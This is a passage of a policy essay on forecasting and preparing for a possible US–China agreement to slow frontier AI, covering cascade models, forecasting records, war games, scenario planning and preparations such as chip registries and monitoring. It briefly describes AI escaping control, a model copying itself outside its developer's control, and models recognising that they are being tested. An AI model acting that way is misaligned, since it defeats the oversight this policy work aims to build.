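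| 2025 | Workshop | The government builds and acquires the first AI that speeds up research tenfold, if it is American and arrives by 2035 | 34% | By 2035 |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040* authors | Plan A happens | 3–15% | Probably not before 2029 |
| Late July 2026 | *AI 2040* authors | Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% | Probably not before 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, according to Lawfare's host | Plan A happens; Plan D happens | 18%; 20% | Probably not before 2029 |

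None of these had a deadline in 2026, and none covered whether company leaders, voters or presidents would come to support slowing down. In January, the project did invite people to forecast public opinion for the year, along with test scores, revenues and how much AI speeds up research. But public opinion is different from policy, and the big changes happened elsewhere.

The claim seems false for the public. Most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023, so a forecaster who expected that to continue would have done well.

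The claim is much more plausible for the companies' leaders. Someone who extrapolated from Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause pledge would have been badly wrong by September. Still, the leaders' statements changed more than their companies' behaviour.

Kokotajlo's own example is the Trump administration, which he says had opposed AI regulation of all sorts, then ordered a stop to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude because it feared that people could get around the model's safeguards. Mowshowitz similarly says that Washington's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would have sounded "rather fantastical" a few months before. These rapid policy changes are good evidence that a government hostile to regulation can act against a particular model when it sees a security threat.

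But they are weak evidence about pacing. An order against one model leaves the company free to train the next, and Trump went on to reject both mandatory licensing and a slowdown. Also, neither Kokotajlo nor Mowshowitz cites a forecast made beforehand. They are recalling what would have seemed likely, and people tend to remember a surprise as bigger or smaller than it was.

Forecasts about Beijing are the hardest to judge. Kokotajlo thought in late July that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. He thought they might change their minds on both points, but said of the first, "Who knows if and when". Ten days earlier, in Shanghai, Xi had warned of loss of control. His warning could be an early sign of the change Kokotajlo had in mind or only a new phrase, and the forecast was too vague for the speech to confirm or refute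 it.

The claim therefore holds for what company leaders said and for Washington's willingness to restrain a single model. But the most important outcome here is a US-Chinese agreement on the pace of frontier AI, and neither government has moved far enough toward one to surprise anyone.

### Why sudden changes are hard to predict

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two nearly identical groups can behave in completely different ways. Each person in his model has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts alone, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

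If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so one person acts instead of 100. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so even an excellent survey of the two groups would find no difference between them.

The stalled group is also very easy to set off, and an incident could do it by changing just one person's mind. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 acts for some unrelated reason, the other joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and soon everyone else.

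The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide their views when honesty is risky. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the participants. Many citizens privately disliked their governments but said otherwise, so each underestimated how many others agreed. Once some people protested openly, it became safer for the next group to join. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier.

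Both models explain why a forecaster could know a lot about AI politics and still miss a sudden change, and why a change may never come even when conditions seem right for it. Kokotajlo notes that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. That is a fair example of a rapid reversal, but nobody keeps a list of the reversals that seemed just as possible and never happened.

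### Do the 2026 endorsements fit these models?

The chief executives' behaviour in September looks like a small cascade, because Altman and others backed Amodei's call within days. A company leader who would have looked weak or foolish making the call alone could make it at much less risk after one or two others had.

The July letter fits the pattern of a public cascade less well, in which a few people sign first and the visible total draws in the rest. It already had more than 1,100 signatures when it was published, and it gained only about 8% more by the next day. The organisers seem to have spared people from having to be the first to sign publicly by collecting names before publication. People may still have signed because they heard that respected colleagues had, but outsiders couldn't have seen this.

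Two other explanations fit both events. Everyone saw the same rapid progress and the same break-ins, so they could have changed their minds separately at about the same time. The commitment problem can also stop a company from slowing down alone, even if nobody there is hiding what they believe.

Anonymous surveys of AI company staff, repeated every few months, would help separate these explanations. If private support for slowing down was already high before July and stayed level while public support grew, Kuran's account would be right. If private support also rose, persuasion caused most of the change. Mowshowitz later described a preference cascade among employees, which is plausible, particularly for people who risked their jobs by speaking, but it remains a guess without such surveys.

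Hidden opinions can't explain much about the American public, who told pollsters years ago what they wanted. They could matter far more in China, where open disagreement is riskier. Forecasts about Chinese policy should therefore be less confident in both directions. But a handful of leaders would make the decision, so a hidden majority among officials or scientists might have no effect.

Friedman doubts that more information or a bigger shock would be enough. He criticises *AI 2040* for an "awakening" theory of politics, in which Chinese leaders don't yet appreciate what superintelligence means and will change course once they do. He thinks they might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international regime. Alexander's account of the scenario includes a similar American awakening, in which several moments like the arrival of Mythos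 lead the government to act.

Friedman raises a strong objection to any forecast of a deal. A shock can quickly convince two governments that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't settle which of them should give up more. This may be why Kokotajlo's odds moved as they did.

The project's war games weakly support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group has run about 100 of them, and that players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down AI in quite a few, though not in most. They usually agreed too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. Players don't have to face voters or generals afterwards, and those who attend may be unusually worried about AI. As forecasts, the games are best treated as a warning that agreement could come too late to help.

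### How good are political forecasts in general?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds.

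Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, he found a small group of consistently accurate volunteers, whom he called superforecasters. They started from how often similar events had happened, broke questions into parts and revised their estimates often, usually by small amounts. But most of the questions closed within about a year, and in his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. The workshop report likewise finds good evidence that superforecasters beat subject experts over one year, but only limited evidence for longer periods.

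*AI 2040* comes from forecasters with good records. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, and that Kokotajlo's older predictions about 2026 have held up well. These records are a reason to take their views of AI progress seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their odds for a treaty, because judging what Xi or a future US president would accept is a different skill.

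Predicting from past cases is hard here too. Of the five major Cold War shocks counted earlier, only one led to an arms control treaty within a year. The chance of seeing exactly one in five would be 33% if the true rate were 10% and 26% if it were 40%, so five cases can't rule out either rate. AI may also have little in common with nuclear weapons, which would make these cases a poor guide.

Tetlock's findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that America or China would never agree, but they don't make agreement likely. The scenario's 3–15% estimate seems reasonable for something as demanding as Plan A, and a forecaster without inside knowledge would have trouble defending a number far outside that range. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, at first thought the scenario needed too many unlikely things to go right. Mowshowitz replies that every detailed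 account of the future includes unlikely events, and so will the actual future. He is right that this doesn't make Plan A less plausible than other detailed scenarios, but it is still a reason to give each one a low probability.

### Which signs are worth watching?

Political forecasters are most reliable on short questions with clear deadlines. A good question might be whether, by 31 December 2027, both governments will have published a text that commits them to limit the compute, capabilities or speed of frontier AI. Dialogues and hotlines wouldn't count, and the answer wouldn't depend on one official's account of a private conversation. Forecasters could also answer this question for 2028 and 2029, and a second one about binding American limits without a treaty.

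In the meantime, some events would be much better evidence than others.

| Sign | Does it concern control or negotiation? | How strong would it be? |
|---|---|---|
| More executives call for a slowdown | Control | Weak, because talk is cheap |
| Congress passes binding limits on AI research | Control | Strong |
| Washington stops another model's release | Control | Moderate, since it may concern one threat |
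| Both governments list the speed of AI development on a dialogue agenda | Negotiation | Moderate |
| Each government lets the other's experts test monitoring equipment in a data centre | Negotiation | Strong, because it exposes something sensitive |
| The two governments use the incident channel | Neither, directly | Weak, because rivals that race also need it |

How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the sign is if a deal is coming than if one isn't. Suppose someone puts the chance of a pacing agreement at 10%. If a joint test of monitoring equipment is four times as likely when a deal is coming as when one isn't, seeing such a test should raise the estimate to about 31%. If another round of talks is only 1.2 times as likely, it should raise the estimate to about 12%.

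## How can governments prepare for an agreement that may never come?

Governments can prepare by starting the slowest work before they know whether there will be a deal, and by favouring measures that would help even without one. Planning for an unlikely agreement can be worthwhile if the preparation takes longer than the opportunity is likely to last.

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban could finish quickly because scientists had already done much of the technical work. If a similar opening for AI came next month and monitoring equipment were still one to two years away, as Alexander estimates, leaders would have to sign without good checks or wait and hope the opening lasted.

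On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. He may have been right about China, but his forecast doesn't settle whether Washington should prepare. The AI Futures Project applies a lower standard than likelihood to Plan A, which it considers "plausible enough to aim for". RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) adds that events could force decisions on leaders this decade, and that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look obvious in hindsight.

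### How much could preparation add?

Suppose there is an 18% chance of a political opening, meaning a period when both governments seriously want a pacing agreement. Suppose also that preparation would raise their chance of turning that opening into a sound agreement from 10% to 50%. Preparation would then raise the overall chance of a sound agreement from 1.8% to 9%.

The gain is the chance of an opening multiplied by the improvement that preparation makes within it, so halving either one halves the gain.

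| Chance of an opening | Preparation adds 10 points | Preparation adds 40 points | Preparation adds 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 4 | 16 | 24 |

The 18% is Kokotajlo's reported estimate for Plan A, so it is the chance of a deal. The chance of an opening must be higher, because some openings won't lead to a deal. If half of them led to Plan A, the chance of an opening would be 36%, and preparation would add about 14 percentage points.

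The 40 points are much harder to defend, since nobody has measured them. They could be far too high if Friedman is right that the main obstacle is deciding which country gives up more, because better equipment can't settle that. The work might also finish late. If it has only an even chance of being ready when the opening comes, the gain falls to 3.6 points. Separately, if a sound agreement has a 48% chance of failing within ten years, as Plan A estimates for its own, preparation adds only about 3.7 points to the chance of a sound agreement that lasts ten years.

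Preparation could also make an opening more likely, for example by showing sceptical officials that inspections work. If it raised the chance of an opening from 18% to 23%, the overall chance of a sound agreement would be 11.5% instead of 1.8%, a gain of 9.7 points. If it frightened a government away and lowered the chance of an opening to 13%, the gain would still be 4.7 points. On these assumptions, preparation makes a sound agreement less likely only if it cuts the chance of an opening by more than four-fifths, to below 3.6%.

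The cost seems modest by comparison. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If spending $5 billion raised the chance of a sound agreement by 7.2 percentage points, it would pay for itself as long as the agreement was worth more than about $69 billion. Amodei fears that a single attack by misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who shares his fears should find the spending easy to justify, though someone who expects AI to cause only ordinary accidents might not.

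### Writing the plan out as a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo and published in October 2025, describes a method for testing proposals. A planner tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. If a government keeps to a treaty that it would gain by breaking, the planner has to explain why.

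The method is meant to expose vague slogans, bad analogies, contradictions and goals that nobody has thought through. For example, many strategies aim to beat China to AGI. Anyone writing a story about such a strategy would have to decide what the United States does with a one-year lead while China starts a crash programme to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access or enjoy faster growth, and each choice leads to a different future.

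A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Turner and Kokotajlo imagine an American company whose AI speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In their story, a law that made companies pay for the harm their AI causes might have prevented some earlier accidents, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do at this point. They accept that such a law could be useful as part of a larger policy.

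The best evidence for the method comes from its use on Plan A. The writers wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that much of the technology for checking the pause didn't exist, so they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed what they recommend governments do today. The example is encouraging, but the people who reported the success also designed the method.

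Turner and Kokotajlo compare writing a story about a plan to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with a bid, which makes bad plans easier to reject. A convincing story doesn't prove that the plan is good. One reader objected that leaders such as Trump don't reliably follow their country's interests, and thought a public insult from Xi could change American policy far more than a theory of incentives would predict. A good test of a plan should therefore include a leader who abandons the deal for a bad reason.

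### Playing against the plan

War games let other people choose how to respond, unlike stories, in which the writer controls every character. Kokotajlo wants policymakers to assign one player to break the plan, as in the Japanese rehearsal for Midway. For a pacing agreement, one team could run the inspections while another tried to defeat them by hiding chips, suing the government or persuading senators to withdraw. The organisers would record what failed first, fix the plan and play again with different people.

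The best-known official-style games have instead tested what participants would recommend to the US president in response to news about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND game called Two Moonshots, in which a simulated National Security Advisor led each discussion. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

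Participants who worried more about falling behind China recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The need for such quick judgments is a good reason to build technical expertise in government before a crisis, whichever group is right.

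Another game in the series, described in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), is less encouraging for supporters of a deal. Participants responding to a biological crisis that AI had made possible thought containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and preferred to invest in medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with companies. A frightening event might therefore lead officials to strengthen their defences without seeking any limit on AI.

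RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of simulations of this kind, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a similar exercise, a full-day workshop that the Canadian think tank ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Games like these let officials practise a decision before they have to make it. But officials can't learn much from these exercises about whether a pacing agreement could survive a determined opponent, because the players weren't trying to break one.

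### Planning for several futures

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) plan for eight possible worlds because a single detailed story can make its author forget that the world may turn out differently. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman previously built AI systems for the US government. Their essay, which Kritik Bakış republished, starts from three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

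Two possible answers to each question produce the eight worlds. The case for restraint is strongest in the four where superintelligence is possible.

| Is catching up easy? | Is China racing? | Prospects for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A mutual agreement is possible but fragile |
| No | No | The United States could comfortably slow down alone |
| Yes | Yes | A deal is hard to enforce, but shared danger could make it more viable |
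| Yes | No | Holding back is more attractive, but China could race in secret |

Policymakers should choose the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what it would do in the most dangerous scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for every scenario. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that one scenario was giving way to another, such as how quickly rivals copied a breakthrough, and would revise the odds of each scenario as the evidence changed.

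For example, a planner might give superintelligence a 50% chance and Chinese racing a 60% chance. If the two were independent, there would be a 30% chance of both, in which case both governments might need a restraint agreement. But they probably aren't independent, because Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how China reacts.

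The matrix is useful for showing which assumptions a policy depends on, but less useful for designing a treaty, because the same cell can include either a cautious American president or a reckless one. The essay's definition of success also includes keeping American advantages over China, which Beijing would have little reason to accept as the purpose of an agreement.

Other groups have developed different sets of scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with experts and combines the main uncertainties into five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities level off. RAND has described eight futures that vary by how centralised AGI development is and who benefits geopolitically. A preparation that helps in several of these sets is less likely to depend on one group's view of AI.

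RAND's contingency frameworks apply this thinking to cooperation with China on AI assurance, which means ways of showing that a system is safe and secure. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises the proposal. It is based on the premise that the United States benefits from keeping the option of working with China later, and it suggests five lines of effort for doing so. This is one analyst's proposal, not the result of a game, but its premise is useful because it could appeal to officials who oppose an agreement today, as long as the preparations don't commit them to one.

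### What should governments prepare first?

Governments should start early on whatever takes longest, even if they would need something else first in a crisis. The lead times below are rough judgements. The one for monitoring tools is Alexander's estimate plus time for the delays Friedman expects.

| Preparation | Likely lead time | Value without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Weeks to months | High |
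| Draft agreements | Months | Low, but they cost little |
| Domestic reporting rules | About a year | High |
| Shared testing methods | One to two years | Moderate to high |
| Chip registry | One to three years | Moderate |
| Monitoring tools | One to three years or more | Moderate |
| Trained negotiators and technical staff | Two to five years | High |

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to create an incident channel, but they still need to settle who staffs it and what justifies an alert. The Center for American Progress suggests that they also define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead them to slow down. For example, they could agree to hold emergency talks if a model copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Regular drills would show whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to act. These preparations would help even if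 both governments kept racing.

Lawyers and engineers could draft several short agreements now, such as a limit on research compute, a ban on AI that improves itself and a temporary halt. They could leave the numbers blank until negotiations began, but negotiators would need to know what effect each number was likely to have. The AI Futures Project guesses in *Plan A*, a post of suggestions for further work, that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. That range is very wide for a treaty. The group also wants to find politically easier versions of Plan A, for instance by having companies publish only some of their research.

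Governments can prepare by adopting domestic reporting rules. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies disclose more about how far they have automated AI research, how they manage the risks and what incidents have occurred. A government can't limit the speed of research sensibly if it doesn't know how fast the research is going. The same information would help it write safety rules or respond to an accident, so reporting rules may be the best preparation for a government that doubts there will ever be a deal.

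**Shared testing methods.** The two countries could compare how they run safety tests, but some exchanges would be risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of hacking ability could also help train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which could help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Negotiators could begin with ways to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, and keep the most dangerous test questions private.

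A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. It would help the United States enforce export controls even if talks with China failed. The longer governments wait to start one, the more unregistered chips investigators will later have to find. If the world's stock of chips doubled each year and none wore out, a registry of new chips that began two years before a deal would cover 75% of the stock when the deal was made. A registry in the United States alone wouldn't show what Chinese factories had made, though it could give China a system to copy.

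For monitoring an agreement, the AI Futures Project prioritises equipment that would let a data centre serve customers but not train new models, and audits that check compliance without exposing private data. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project to develop verification technology, including controls built into chips. Some of this technology could help companies detect theft or unauthorised training even without a deal. But much of the spending would make sense only if governments expected to use the technology for an agreement.

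**Negotiators and technical staff.** Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that political will may not produce cooperation if agencies can't evaluate models, define thresholds or approve the next step. The two leaders' endorsement then creates "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where many senior officials change with each administration. Permanent staff could preserve knowledge between presidents. They should include both diplomats and engineers, since a mismatch between the two delegations contributed to the poor talks in Geneva in 2024.

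These teams could also write plans for specific emergencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists the discovery of unacceptable risks, threats of military action, the theft of a model and an adversary's development of AGI. Most of these could happen without a pacing agreement, so the plans would remain useful.

### What if no agreement comes?

Some strategies are meant to work without any limit on the pace of AI development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an adversary's military AI, so that the United States can avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the technology takes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance,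 as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Both approaches would protect a country against some of the ways an agreement might fail. They protect less well against loss of control, because defences that work against today's models may not work against much more capable ones. A government that fears loss of control should keep preparing for a pacing agreement while it strengthens its defences.

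*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and identifies "no-regret" steps that a government could take before choosing a strategy. Reporting rules and technical staff come closest to being no-regret. Monitoring equipment doesn't fully qualify, so supporters should defend it as insurance and admit that the money may be wasted.

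### Could preparing do harm?

A plan can fix people's attention on the wrong future. Turner and Kokotajlo call this perhaps the biggest risk of their method, because people tend to think an event is more likely after imagining it in detail. They recommend writing several scenarios and choosing policies that work in many of them. The AI Futures Project has proposed stories about an indefinite halt, limits on chips and a single international AI project, among others. This would help, but writers who share the same beliefs about AI could repeat the same mistake in every scenario. Economists, Chinese policy experts and people who expect slow progress should write some of them.

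Preparation might also look like weakness. If Washington seems eager for a deal, Beijing could conclude that it fears losing and demand more. Governments can reduce this danger by presenting the work as ordinary security planning and making no concessions in advance. A chip registry, for instance, strengthens export controls. By the earlier calculation, preparation could discourage some openings for a deal and still be worthwhile. But that calculation leaves out the harm from worse terms, so announcing how much compute the United States would give up would probably be a mistake.

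Preparation could also give false comfort, especially through a hotline, which officials can announce as progress before anyone has tested it. Companies might race harder if they believe governments can slow them down later. The best safeguard is to publish the results of realistic tests, including failures. Domestic safety rules should take effect without waiting for a treaty, so that nobody can use the treaty plan as a reason to delay them.

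The most troubling risk of preparing a plan in advance is that a frightened government adopts it without checking whether it fits the emergency. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that monitoring all computing in real time could be as frightening as superintelligence. Draft agreements should therefore have narrow powers and expiry dates. For example, an emergency limit on training could end after 90 days unless Congress renewed it. Leaders who panic without a plan will still do something, and it may well be worse than a text that critics have had years to examine. This argument for preparing drafts is persuasive only if governments publish them early enough for critics to change them.

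### When should a government drop the plan?

A failed summit or a hostile speech would be a poor reason to stop preparing, because Khrushchev rejected a partial test ban for years before accepting one. A long wait without an opening should count for more. If an 18% chance of an opening were spread evenly over four years, two years without one would leave about a 9% chance in the remaining two. Preparation that raised the chance of agreement during an opening by 40 points would then raise the overall chance by less than 4 points. Finishing might still be worthwhile if most of the money had already been spent and the remaining work was cheap.

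Technical failure would be a stronger reason. If skilled attackers kept defeating the monitoring equipment and engineers couldn't fix it by an agreed date, the government should abandon that design. It should also reconsider any plan based on large data centres if companies could train frontier models on small, scattered machines. Another reader of the blog expects new kinds of hardware to gain ground around 2030–35 and run models like today's best on about 20 watts. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so even if this prediction came true, it wouldn't by itself make data centre inspections useless.

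A long plateau in AI capabilities would weaken the case for limiting speed, but governments would still need defences against misuse. If AI research became fully automated before any agreement, a plan that required years of negotiation would be too late, and governments would need emergency measures instead. Each preparation should have its own review date and conditions for stopping, so that a government can stop using a monitoring device that fails without closing the incident channel or dismissing its technical staff.
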